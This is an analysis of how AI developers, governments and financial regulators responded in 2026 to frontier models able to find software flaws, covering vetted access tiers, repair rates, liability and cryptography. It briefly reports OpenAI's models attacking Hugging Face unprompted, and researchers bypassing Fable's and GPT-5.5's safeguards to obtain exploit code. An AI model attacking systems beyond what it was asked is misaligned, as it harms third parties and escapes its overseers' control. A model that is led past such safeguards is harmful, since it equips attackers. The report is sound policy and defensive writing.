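It is hard to say how long a head start Mythos Preview gave defenders. GPT-5.5, a comparable model, came out roughly two weeks later, but with safeguards. Defenders had between three and seven months before attackers could download a similar model, depending on whether Kimi K3 was close enough in July or attackers had to wait for its successor in November.

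### Two designs that became one

Anthropic launched Project Glasswing on 7 April 2026, giving eleven outside partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, access to its Mythos Preview model (*Project Glasswing*, 2026). More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access, but the public did not. Anthropic offered these organisations and the partners up to $100 million in free usage and gave $4 million to open-source security groups. On 2 June, it announced that it was adding about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026).

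OpenAI released GPT-5.5 to everyone and gave verified security workers fewer restrictions through its Trusted Access for Cyber programme. In April the company was already expanding the programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI expands its cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted researchers*.

OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) illustrates the levels of access with a request to write a working exploit for a published flaw. Standard GPT-5.5 refuses and offers safer help, such as a tool that checks for vulnerable versions. With trusted access, the model writes the exploit but won't run it against a live system. GPT-5.5-Cyber, which OpenAI gave to a smaller group, does both. OpenAI trained that version mainly to refuse less and didn't expect it to be much more skilled than GPT-5.5.

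Anthropic's design protects the public better if safeguards fail, because outsiders have no access to the model. OpenAI's design reaches far more defenders, but it depends on safeguards that AISI's testers bypassed. Nobody has measured which design led to more repairs for each attack it made possible, so choosing between them requires judgement.

Each company has since adopted part of the other's approach. Anthropic now sells Fable, a heavily safeguarded public version of its best model, alongside the restricted Mythos. OpenAI kept Astra's strongest cyber functions for a limited group, according to Fried's *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber capabilities* (2026). On 5 November it released GPT-6 Cyber, a security version of Astra, to selected customers in the "Red" tier of its Daybreak programme. It plans to extend access to everyone in that tier, according to Bot Mutiny's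 *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical* (2026).

In October, Anthropic opened its vetting scheme to many more applicants and moved Glasswing's members into the top tier. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* sets out the terms:

| Tier | Who can apply | Work it allows | Users and waiting time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Organisations and individuals with a paid plan | Responding to incidents, analysing malicious software, confirming flaws | No default limit for organisations; about two days |
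| Red Team Access | Organisations that test defences by attacking them with permission | Authorised break-in tests, writing exploits | Up to 75 people; two weeks or more |
| Specialized Access | Organisations that test systems such as power grids and interbank transfers | The riskiest authorised tests | Up to 25 people; no target, and the US government takes part in the review |

All three tiers include Mythos 5.2, a stronger successor to Mythos Preview. In April only about 50 organisations could use Mythos Preview, but now an independent researcher with a passport and a paid account can apply to use Mythos 5.2.

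The lowest tier allows much less than the one above it. The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026) reports a test of Claude Opus 5.5 on 50 cyber tasks. The safeguards blocked all 50 for an ordinary user, 46 for someone with Defense Access, and none for a Red Team user. The model completed 34 tasks for the Red Team user, as many as it did without safeguards. A bad vetting decision is therefore most dangerous in the upper tiers.

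A hospital or bank that might need Defense Access should apply before an emergency, because even a two-day wait is too long during a break-in. Hugging Face found in July that commercial models refused to analyse its attack logs.

### Many flaws found, few fixed

Glasswing's partners found flaws quickly. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), a progress report of 22 May, says about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws. By October, Anthropic had counted at least 129,000 verified flaws of all severities that partners had found between April and July. Anthropic thinks the true impact is at least five times higher because only some partners answered its survey, but this estimate assumes the others found flaws at a similar rate.

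Repairs are easier to track in open-source software, which Anthropic scans itself. In April, 99% of the flaws Mythos Preview had found were still unfixed, according to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*. The next table combines the May report, a repair count from the Cloud Security Alliance's *Project Glasswing* (2026), and the November figures from Anthropic's public dashboard (2026).

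| Open-source flaws | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to the software's maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Fixed | 97 | 629 |
| Fixed, as a share of those reported | 6% | 12% |
| Fixed, as a share of those found | 0.4% | 1.7% |

The share of reported flaws with a fix has doubled, but the April figure covered every possible flaw the model had found. By that measure, more than 98% were still unfixed in November. Many of these have not been checked by a person, and some will prove to be false alarms or too minor to matter.

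Between the two dates, maintainers fixed about 23 flaws a week and received about 150 new reports a week. At that pace, they would need almost four years to clear the existing reports, even if Anthropic sent no more. That estimate probably overstates the problem, since the dashboard may miss some fixes and maintainers will reasonably ignore some reports.

*Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports a harsher assessment from Patrick Garrity, a researcher at the security company VulnCheck. He found only 217 entries marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger, a different count from the dashboard's 629. Since September, Anthropic had added 4,613 entries, of which 1,668 were duplicates, and only 15 fixes had appeared.

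Some vulnerability reports take up volunteers' time for little benefit. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used program cURL, received 45 reports from Anthropic. He had analysed 34 when he reported that 19 were not vulnerabilities and six were real but of low severity. Anthropic says outside firms confirmed 94.2% of the findings they reviewed, but that rate includes duplicates and flaws that maintainers are unlikely to fix. It also doesn't cover the 3,225 findings that Anthropic sent to maintainers directly, many without an independent check.

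Companies repair their own code much faster than open-source maintainers do. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of the Firefox browser while testing Mythos Preview. Anthropic's business customers used the public model Claude Opus 4.7 to fix more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks, over three times as many as open-source maintainers have fixed from Anthropic's reports in seven months. An ordinary model used by staff who can change the code seems to improve security more than the best model without such staff. Anthropic has moved some way towards this view. In August, its *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* announced $35 million in credits for patching open-source software and related work.

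Defenders also have to repeat this work with each stronger model. Months after Mozilla's clean-up, OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber found 81 previously unknown flaws in Firefox that Mozilla rated as high severity. The clean-up was still useful, because attackers with a Mythos-level model can no longer use the 271 flaws it fixed. But a head start lasts only until the next model, and maintainers who are still fixing the last batch of flaws will already be behind when the next batch arrives.

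Attackers had used only two of the 300 publicly credited flaws that Garrity examined in September. This could mean that the fixes came in time or that most of the flaws were never attractive to criminals, but the number alone isn't enough to tell which.

### The Fable 5 order

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to its Glasswing partners. They share one underlying model, but Fable's safeguards pass risky requests to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. Three days later, the US government ordered Anthropic to block all foreign nationals from both models, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic announced in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it would switch both models off for everyone because it couldn't check users' nationality in real time.

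The government didn't explain its concern in detail in its letter. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the order followed a report by Amazon researchers who had bypassed Fable's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit a flaw.

Anthropic then gave the same tasks to other models. Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7 all found the flaws, and every model it tested could write the exploit code, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic had an obvious interest in getting that result.

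The company trained a new classifier, which blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases but also blocks harmless programming requests more often. On 26 June the government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on Fable on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access to that model worldwide the next day. Talks about access to Mythos 5 for the other Glasswing partners, including those abroad, were still going on when Anthropic announced this.

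If Anthropic's tests are right, the order did almost nothing to stop attackers from doing what the Amazon report described. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 stayed on sale, and both could find those flaws without a trick. In the earlier illustration with four equally capable developers, withdrawing one model cut the attacker's chances by ten percentage points. Here the benefit was close to zero, and every customer lost access to the withdrawn model.

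The government had a better reason to worry about what other requests might get past Fable's safeguards. Fable's underlying model was better at attacks than its public rivals, so a bypass that worked for all kinds of requests would have given criminals abilities they couldn't get from those rivals. Testers had not found one, but officials couldn't be certain of that on 12 June. A pause of a few days to check would have been defensible, but a ban based on nationality was a poor way to get one because it would have cut off Canadian hospitals and left American criminals with access.

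The US government restricted Anthropic's models and also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at first, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026). Treating similar models alike makes more sense for a shared threat, but companies and their customers still had no published rule to plan by. Christopher Padilla, a former head of US export administration, said the episode showed "the risks of ad hoc, transactional policymaking", according to Paubox, a company that sells secure email.

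Users abroad should treat an American model like any other supplier that might fail without notice. A German bank that checked its code with Fable would have lost the tool overnight, with no date for its return. Anthropic's older models kept working, so the bank could have switched to one its staff had already tested. It should also have a second developer's model set up, and an open-weight model on its own computers, where no government can switch it off remotely.

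### Who decides which defenders count?

Selective access favours large and well-connected organisations. Most of Glasswing's launch partners were big American technology companies. Later additions included NATO and the EU's cyber agency, according to a Financial Times report cited by Techzine. A water company in a country outside NATO and the EU was much less likely to get access.

The best defence of this choice is that a repair reaches more people than access does. When Mozilla fixes Firefox, everyone who installs the update is safer, including people in countries with no Glasswing member. With few places to offer, it makes sense to give them to the makers of the most widely used software. But their work doesn't repair custom software used only by a regional hospital. In June, when about 200 organisations had the most advanced tools, Anthropic itself thought that hundreds of thousands of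 organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need them.

The new tiers reduce this inequality but do not remove it. A small testing firm that lacks the standard industry credentials can get Red Team Access if it is at least a year old, employs two certified testers and can document recent work. These checks are reasonable, but a capable newcomer in a country with few certified testers will struggle to pass them.

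A second objection is that AI companies now decide who is trustworthy. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reports that organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview. A security company without access may lose business to a rival that has it, and the developer choosing between them also wants to sell its product. Anthropic can narrow or withdraw access at its "sole discretion" if it sees activity that violates its policies. It needs some such power because it may have to cut off a stolen account within minutes, but it could give reasons afterwards and publish how many applicants it refuses, by country and organisation size.

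Anthropic suggested in April that an independent body might eventually be the best host for large security projects like Glasswing. Such a body could also vet organisations that want access to the models. One check could then serve several developers, and an organisation that lost access to one model could move to another without applying again. The body would take time to set up, and a single mistaken approval would give the wrong organisation access to several models.

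Wider access also makes leaks more likely. If 1,000 organisations each enrolled 75 people and one person in 10,000 misused the model or lost control of an account, seven or eight attackers would get the model's help with few restrictions. Anthropic's limits on user numbers, login requirements and monitoring of vetted users are therefore worth some inconvenience.

### Biology has no patch

Anthropic has begun to vet biologists in a similar way. In June it planned to give some biomedical researchers a model with its cyber safeguards but without its biology and chemistry ones, according to the technology site VKTR. IntuitionLabs' *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* (2026) describes the resulting Life Sciences Verification Program as invite-only. Approval for security work doesn't remove the biology safeguards, which stay in place in every tier of the cyber programme.

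The reasoning behind a head start doesn't carry over well to biology. Once a software company has repaired a flaw, attackers can't use it against anyone who has installed the patch. A biologist who learns how a virus could become more dangerous has no comparably quick way to protect people. The nearest equivalent to a patch is a vaccine, which took nearly eleven months for COVID-19. A head start of three to seven months, like the one for Mythos Preview, would not be long enough.

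Vetted access is still useful in biology, mainly because it reduces the harm safeguards do to research. When Fable 5.1's filters flag a biology question, the weaker Opus 5 may answer it instead, so IntuitionLabs advises researchers to record which model replied. A vaccine team whose questions are flagged every day has good reason to want an exemption from the filters.

Some biologists could also use a head start to strengthen defences directly. Developers of DNA screening software could use a strong model to look for dangerous sequences that their checks miss, then update the software before the public gets the same model. The update would be fairly similar to a security patch, protecting every supplier that installs it. Groups that develop tests for new germs or monitor sewage could benefit too, although their improvements take longer to reach hospitals.

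Vetting has to be stricter than in cybersecurity because the people who would qualify, those with training and laboratory access, are probably also the people who gain the most from these models. Checking a passport and an employer's name confirms who they are but not what they plan to do. The developer should therefore approve a particular project, ask the university's biosafety officer to confirm it, and restore the safeguards when the project ends. This would be slow for thousands of applicants, which is a reason to keep the numbers small for now and start with teams whose work protects other people.

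## Should regulators write new rules or enforce the ones they have?

Regulators should mostly enforce the rules they already have for banks and other supervised firms, because they can do so within weeks and the rules work whichever AI model an attacker used. They need new rules for AI developers and many software makers, because financial supervisors mostly have no authority over them. In 2026, financial authorities in many countries quickly tightened what they expect of firms, but the main American proposals for regulating AI developers were still bills or drafts in December.

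### Three places to act

A government can regulate the companies that develop AI models, the industries that attackers target, or the chokepoints that attackers must pass through. Rules for industries and chokepoints don't need to mention AI, so nobody has to amend CISA's three-day patching order or a DNA screening law when another developer reaches the same capability level.

Rules for developers need more careful wording. A rule that names one company or model loses most of its value once a rival catches up. In April that took 16 days, from Anthropic's announcement of Mythos Preview to OpenAI's release of GPT-5.5. The US order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5 had this fault because it left other models on sale that could find the same flaws. A better rule would name the capability, for example by requiring outside tests of the safeguards on any model that can break into a defended company network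 without human help. The rule would then apply to each developer as soon as its model reached that level.

Capability is harder to measure than size, though. A draft American law from June, the Great American AI Act, put its main duties on developers with gross revenue above $500 million in the previous year, according to ArcaMax. Anyone can check that figure in a company's accounts, but a developer with $400 million in revenue and an equally dangerous model would escape those duties. Capability tests also go out of date, as AISI found when Mythos Preview solved all of its longest tasks. A workable law could use revenue or computing power to decide which developers must submit to testing, and the test results to decide which protections they must put in place.

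The US government has begun to regulate AI models by capability, but partly in secret. An executive order of 2 June told agencies to develop a classified process for measuring models' cyber abilities, as GRC Report's *White House Unveils AI Security Framework Built on Industry Cooperation* explains. Officials can designate some models as "covered frontier models", and CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order* notes that the White House chief of staff has a role in this. Developers can also submit models for a voluntary review before release. The White House chose not to publish the terms, so only participating companies know them, according to the AI Now Institute's *The New Secret White House AI Rulebook*.

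Officials have good reason to hide the test questions, because developers could train their models on them and attackers could learn from them. They have less reason to hide the results. A public notice that three developers' models had passed a certain capability level could help a hospital, even if the hospital didn't know how officials had tested the models.

### A private meeting with five banks

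Regulators have done more in finance than in any other industry. On 7 April 2026, the day Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve chair Jerome Powell briefed the heads of Bank of America, Citigroup, Goldman Sachs, Morgan Stanley and Wells Fargo on what the model could do. They had also invited the head of JPMorgan, who couldn't attend. The meeting produced no rules, written record or public statement.

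The meeting was a fast way to warn five large banks, but it left out thousands of smaller ones, as well as hospitals and power companies that run much of the same software. Ovais Rehman Shah, a master's student at Cornell Law School, criticises the procedure in *A Procedural Framework for Frontier-AI Cyber Risk Convenings*, published in Notice & Comment. He points out that the chief executives left with important information but no indication of what they were now legally expected to do with it.

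The Treasury Secretary's private warning could matter in court if one of the five banks later suffers a serious breach. Shareholders could argue that the directors ignored a clear warning. Investors could claim that the bank hid a risk it knew about, and the Federal Trade Commission could call its security unreasonable given what its chief executive had been told. No court has yet decided whether such a warning can support these claims. Without a record, neither side could easily prove what the warning was.

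Shah wants the financial regulators and CISA to issue joint guidance on such meetings. The guidance would describe the kind of finding that justifies a meeting and list who must attend, including major energy and healthcare organisations. After each meeting, the regulators would send every participant a confidential written summary. The participant would pass this to its board's risk committee and record what it did in response. The agencies could issue the guidance as a supervisory letter, without the long public procedure that a formal rule requires.

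Regulators may prefer to leave no record, because lawyers can demand documents in a lawsuit and a written warning limits what regulators can say later. Shah replies that the banks' lawyers are already working out what the meeting required of them, and that regulators can't correct the lawyers' conclusions. He seems right about the banks that attended. A confidential summary wouldn't help banks that didn't attend, which need at least a shorter version without the sensitive details.

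One of Shah's conditions, that a model's abilities be well above anything that came before, also works poorly when several developers are involved. Mythos Preview met this condition in April, but GPT-5.5 did not, because it was only about as good as Mythos Preview. Kimi K3.1 Pro wouldn't have met it in November either, although its release gave attackers Mythos-level abilities without safeguards. Regulators should therefore also warn firms when a known capability becomes much easier to get.

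### Eleven jurisdictions, no separate AI regime

Most authorities acted more openly than this. Crisanto and colleagues reviewed how financial authorities in eleven jurisdictions had responded to Mythos Preview by September 2026. The review covers only what the authorities announced, so it can't show whether banks became safer.

| Form of response | Where | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Letters, bulletins or statements to firms | Australia, Canada, the EU, Hong Kong, Japan, South Africa, the UK | The European Central Bank wrote to bank chief executives, asking them to secure their systems before an attack |
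| Joint groups of officials and firms | Hong Kong, Japan, Singapore | Singapore's central bank and its banking association set up a task force to develop guidance |
| Faster inspections | Germany | The regulator BaFin created a division for short "IT spotlight" inspections |
| Speeches, testimony or reports | Spain, the US | The Federal Reserve's head of supervision told Congress that AI was greatly speeding up the discovery of flaws |

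Crisanto and colleagues found that authorities were generally tightening existing expectations instead of creating separate AI rules for cyber security. The authorities told firms to do familiar things faster and made boards more clearly responsible. The few new expectations concern the AI agents that banks use. Crisanto and colleagues think banks should log what each agent does, limit the data and tools it can reach, have a person approve high-impact actions, and be able to stop the agent reliably.

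Regulators were able to act quickly by using existing rules. Australia's banking regulator wrote to its industry 23 days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. In Britain, the FCA, the Bank of England and the Treasury published a joint statement 38 days after the announcement. The statement contains no new requirements, but the law firm Baker McKenzie reads it as a clear signal of how the FCA expects firms to apply the existing ones (*FCA reinforces supervisory expectations for frontier AI*, 2026). A bank that ignores the statement could therefore breach a rule that officials wrote before these models existed.

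A regulator can act quickly by sending a letter that changes what an old rule means in practice, but this skips the consultation in which firms and the public could object. A small bank may also struggle to tell whether the letter is advice or an obligation. Both problems are tolerable when the letter tells banks to patch software faster, which few people would oppose in principle, but they would be more serious if a regulator used the same method to restrict which AI tools a bank may buy.

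### Warnings about the whole system

Supervisors mostly instruct banks one at a time, while the authorities that watch the whole financial system worry about failures that spread. The ESRB, one of those authorities, issued a warning on systemic risks from frontier AI. In its July report, it says its policy options apply to any current frontier model with such abilities, not only to particular ones, which is the approach a shared threat requires.

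On 31 August, the Financial Stability Board, which the G20 countries created after the 2008 crisis, published a letter to finance ministers and central bank governors. The board's chair, Bank of England governor Andrew Bailey, called cyber risk from frontier AI the "most immediate concern" for the global financial system (Martin, 2026, *Cyber risk from frontier AI poses 'most immediate concern'*). He wanted financial firms and their technology suppliers to prepare for disruption at several firms at once. He also warned that faster patching may cause its own problems if testing and recovery can't keep up (Infosecurity Magazine, *Financial Stability Board Sounds the Alarm Over Frontier AI Risks*).

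These warnings are consistent with the regulators' decision to rely on existing rules, but they suggest that regulators should enforce those rules more strictly than a bank would choose for itself. A bank bears only part of the damage when it fails, and the IMF's *Artificial Intelligence and Cybersecurity in the Financial Sector* (2026) concludes that private firms have too little incentive to manage cyber risk well. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a faster patching team costs a bank $3 million a year, saves it $2 million in expected losses, and saves other firms and customers $4 million. The bank won't hire the team, even though hiring it would leave the bank, other firms and customers $3 million better off in total. A supervisor that counts the losses outside the bank can correct this under its present powers.

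Supervisors in different countries also have to be similarly strict, because their banks share suppliers. In August, the EU's three supervisory authorities for banking, insurance and securities markets called for a more consistent approach, according to Cyprus Mail's *EU watchdogs urge tougher AI cyber risk controls for financial sector* (2026).

By December, the advice to European regulators had become more urgent. *European regulators warned financial firms face AI cyber crisis* (Clancy, 2026) reports calls for "quick and dirty" answers and for action on poor patching by big technology companies. Financial supervisors can provide quick answers themselves, but they have much less power over how technology companies patch.

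### Who the existing rules miss

The case for using existing rules is that the system for enforcing them already works. Supervisors have inspectors who know the banks, and both sides know the rules and the penalties. A new law could take years, and by the time it took effect, it might describe models no longer in use.

*AI Cybersecurity Can't Wait for Washington*, from the American think tank AEI, argues for relying on government even less and letting industry lead, because industry acts sooner. Its example is Anthropic's decision to let Glasswing partners share what they learn with regulators, software maintainers and the public. Anthropic did act quickly, but its terms bind only its own partners. OpenAI's customers could find the same flaws under different terms, so Anthropic's rule, though good, doesn't determine how the rest of the industry handles them.

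Existing financial rules fall short because they apply mainly to financial firms. Banks depend on long chains of commercial and open-source software, according to a bulletin from the Bank for International Settlements (BIS). A supervisor can tell a bank to press its software supplier for a patch but usually can't order the supplier to write one, and a small bank has little influence over a company the size of Microsoft.

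The EU has done the most to close this gap, with laws it passed before these models existed. Its Digital Operational Resilience Act lets financial supervisors inspect technology suppliers they have designated as critical to the industry. The Cyber Resilience Act will require makers of most software and connected devices sold in the EU to fix vulnerabilities without delay and supply security updates. But its main duties start only in December 2027, and they largely exempt the volunteers who write open-source software. That exemption is sensible, because a fine wouldn't give an unpaid maintainer more time, but it means someone else has to pay for fixing their software.

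Few other industries have supervisors as well staffed as those in finance. In the United States, CISA would be the natural agency to help water companies and hospitals, but the White House left it out of its AI task force. Experts told Geller (*As the White House touts its AI task force*, 2026) that this omission could hamper the group's work with infrastructure operators. Extending existing rules to such industries may therefore require money for inspectors more than new legal text.

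### Rules for AI developers

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three serious proposals in Congress for regulating frontier AI developers. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models, let the government block dangerous ones and leave stronger state laws in place.

The FRONTIER Act began in July as a bipartisan bill whose requirements varied with the size of the developer, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, has since revised it, and her version is the least prescriptive of the three, with no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Both bills would have independent organisations do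 the testing.

The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would put government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies use or release them. Models would have to meet government safety standards. The government could also make companies limit how fast their models' capabilities grow.

| Rule or proposal | Would it act on several developers at once? | How quickly? |
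|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Yes, through outside evaluations, but without binding federal standards | Not yet law |
| MONITOR Act | Yes, but by approving each model separately | Not yet law |
| SAFE AI Act | Yes, through common safety standards | Emergency orders to halt almost at once after enactment; most other measures after 18 months |
| EU AI Act and its code of practice | Yes, for models trained with a very large amount of computing | Duties since August 2025; fines possible since August 2026 |
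| UK bill | Depends on the text | Promised in 2024, no date |

All of the American proposals would cover more than one company, but a regulator that approves models one at a time could still treat a shared capability inconsistently. For example, it might approve one developer's model in March, discover in May that such models are more dangerous than it thought, and block an equally capable rival in June. The block would protect hardly anyone while the first model stayed on sale. It would also take a tool away from defenders. Australia's banking regulator calls this danger sovereign access risk when a foreign government makes the decision. To avoid this inconsistency, the regulator has to reopen earlier approvals whenever it changes its assessment of how dangerous a capability is. Common standards, such as those in the SAFE AI Act, make that easier.

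None of these laws would let regulators recall an open-weight model that people have already downloaded. Congress could forbid American companies to host or sell a dangerous open-weight model, but this would inconvenience honest users more than criminals.

The delay in the SAFE AI Act is longer than the preparation window. If Congress passed it in March 2027, most of its measures would start in September 2028. If open-weight models lag closed ones by four to seven months, they would match the hacking abilities of March 2027's best closed models by October 2027, almost a year before those measures started. Only the act's emergency orders could be used within the window.

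Congress can draft AI bills quickly but has trouble passing them. The sponsors of the FRONTIER Act turned a discussion draft into a bill in seven weeks, according to *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*. But none of the 11 AI bills that had cleared committees by mid-September had reached the House floor, Saxena (2026) reports in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*. Bills that haven't passed will lapse when this Congress ends in January. Hashim and colleagues report that Democrats will then take control, which may help the two bills that only Democrats now lead, though the president could still veto them.

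A regulator would also need enough testers. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) argues that another plan, which would require developers to get an assessment before release, would have real force only if CAISI had the staff and tools to keep up with every new model. The institute thinks that with only about five frontier developers, government testers could be faster and more independent than a new industry of private assessors. This favours the SAFE AI Act's approach over that of the other two bills, at least while the number of developers stays small.

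The White House can move faster than Congress. Hashim and colleagues report that a White House group called the SI Force has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors. A later administration could drop this demand just as quickly, so it is a useful stopgap but a poor basis for a company's long-term plans.

The EU's AI Act already requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks. The law presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations, and open-weight models are not exempt. Developers can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025. Companies that sign the code's safety chapter have to examine several named risks, including computer attacks and chemical and biological weapons. This approach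 is much like the two-step design suggested above, because the EU uses computing power to decide who is covered and dangerous capabilities to decide what they must examine.

The Commission can also restrict a model or order it off the EU market. It is less certain how well the Commission can use these powers, because Crisanto and colleagues report that it plans to set up its own capacity to evaluate models, including their cyber abilities, only in 2027.

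Britain's government promised in July 2024 to legislate for developers of the most powerful models, but it has not published a bill. AISI tests models by agreement with the companies, so it can test a new one without waiting for Parliament. These tests have produced some of the best public evidence on computer attacks. But AISI can't stop a release, and a developer could stop cooperating.

### Who should pay after an attack?

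Liability, the legal duty to pay for harm, could make companies more careful without officials having to inspect every model. The SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. That would fit the break-in at Hugging Face, which OpenAI's models attacked without anyone asking them to. It fits less well when a criminal uses a model to attack a bank, because the model is then doing what its user intended.

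Misuse is also where it matters most that several developers have the capability. A bank that sues one developer may have to show that the attack wouldn't have happened without that developer's model. The developer can answer that the criminal would have got the same help from a rival, and every other developer could say the same. The attack on the Mexican agencies involved models from two companies, which would make blame even harder to divide. California's highest court faced a related problem in 1980, when it allowed a woman harmed by a drug to sue several makers, each liable in proportion to its market share, because she couldn't identify whose pills her mother had taken.

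Market shares would be a poor guide here, since a small developer with weak safeguards may attract most of the criminals. A law could instead base liability on whether each developer's safeguards met a set standard, regardless of what help criminals could have found elsewhere. Congress would have to write that standard. The Institute for Security and Technology found that the plan it reviewed had not done so and stated liability only as a general principle. Even a good standard would do little against a foreign developer that releases open-weight models and has no property in the country where the victim sues.

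In November, the White House's AI task force recommended reducing liability for companies, but accounts differ on which ones. Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), citing a CSIS newsletter, reports that the task force wanted to limit the regulatory liability of companies affected by AI-driven cyberattacks. Agencies would give at least 12 months of flexibility to companies that voluntarily report flaws and incidents in good faith. The French technology site LeMagIT, in *IA : les États-Unis veulent laisser les modèles jouer en paix* (2026), instead describes leniency towards AI companies whose models carry out attacks.

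The first account probably describes the main aim. A Reuters report in The Express Tribune, *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* (2026), also describes a discussion of how infrastructure operators could report attacks without fear of legal consequences. But both accounts could be partly right if the promise covers any company that reports an incident, since an AI developer might then qualify after its own model attacked someone.

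Protecting victims who report attacks makes sense, because a water company that expects a fine has a reason to keep quiet while the same attacker moves on to other utilities. The task force also argued that existing cyber security standards may be out of date, and it is hard to justify punishing a company for following a standard that no longer works. Yet 12 months of leniency would cover the period in which open-weight models are likely to match GPT-6 Astra, when supervisors most need firms to patch quickly. It would be safer for regulators to promise only that they won't use a voluntary report against the company that made it, and to keep their power to punish a company that left a known flaw open for months.

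The case for sparing AI developers is much weaker. They choose how to test their models and how well to contain them, whereas Hugging Face had no say in OpenAI's test. A developer that reports an incident promptly might deserve a smaller fine, but it should still pay for the damage.

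## How can rival developers and governments share warnings?

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The two rivals issued a joint warning without revealing how the weaknesses work. Developers can withhold such details when people can protect themselves without them, as they largely can here. Many other warnings have to reach one particular organisation quickly, and existing channels can easily fail to deliver them.

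While testing unreleased models, researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI found weaknesses in cryptography, the use of mathematics to keep messages secret and prove who sent them. According to the companies' joint statement (Anthropic, 2026), the weaknesses have always existed and pose no immediate threat to the public. The companies told the US government first and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They named no algorithms and are withholding their methods.

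Three days earlier, the National Security Agency, which breaks foreign codes and protects US government secrets, had publicly warned operators of the most sensitive American networks to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography (NSA, 2026). These newer methods are designed to resist a future quantum computer. In a joint statement with CISA and the White House cyber office, the NSA added that the discoveries did not present "an immediate and widespread threat".

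Britain's NCSC confirmed on 3 December that the discovery was new, valid and relevant to algorithms in use. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) reports that the agency had learned of it from the US through classified channels. Its chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, didn't expect criminals to be able to exploit it.

An algorithm can be seriously weakened and still be safe for now. The best published attack on a 256-bit elliptic curve, a common type of cryptography, takes about 2¹²⁸ steps. If someone found one that took 2¹¹⁰ steps, cryptographers would call the curve broken, because the attack would be about 260,000 times faster. But a machine performing a billion billion steps a second would still need about 41 million years to complete it. These figures are only an illustration, since the real ones are secret. *NSA urges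 faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) notes that researchers expect the attacks to improve.

Secrecy is also unlikely to last. If two companies found weaknesses separately, a third could too. Anthropic and OpenAI point out that "American labs are not the only research labs". Withholding the methods gives defenders more time, but nobody can say how much.

### What a bank or hospital can do

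A bank doesn't need to know which algorithm is weak if it should replace all the likely ones anyway. Most of today's web encryption relies on RSA or elliptic curves. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) quotes Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, who had received a briefing and advised people to assume the problem affects both. The Financial Times later reported that the findings don't break RSA-2048, a widely used version. A bank should still replace it eventually, because a large enough quantum computer could break it. NIST (2026) remains confident in its post-quantum standards, so the bank knows what to move to.

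The NSA advises organisations to start by listing where they use cryptography, including in their suppliers' products, then assess the risks and decide what to replace first. To help decide, an organisation can use a rule associated with the mathematician Michele Mosca, adding the number of years the data must stay secret to the number of years the switch will take. If someone could break the encryption within that total, some of the data is at risk, because spies can record messages now and decrypt them later. A hospital that needs to keep genetic test results secret for 40 years and takes four years to switch needs encryption that will last 44 years. A bank's one-time login code is useless after a few minutes, so replacing the encryption that protects it is less urgent.

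Long-lived equipment also needs early attention. Many machines check a digital signature before accepting new built-in software, and the NSA warns that the algorithm behind this check may be hard or impossible to update later. A hospital buying a scanner in 2027 should therefore require post-quantum signatures in the contract. For systems that can't switch yet, *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that the NSA's guidance suggests larger versions of established algorithms, such as 3,072-bit RSA, as a stopgap.

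The new cryptographic standards may also need replacing one day. On 30 November, Anthropic published a theoretical attack on lattice cryptography, the mathematics behind them. *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) reports that outside cryptographers judged the attack interesting but no threat to systems in use. NCSC's *Cryptographic agility* (2026) treats the ability to change algorithms easily as part of the move to the new standards. A bank that has to rewrite its payment software each time an algorithm changes should fix that problem during this move.

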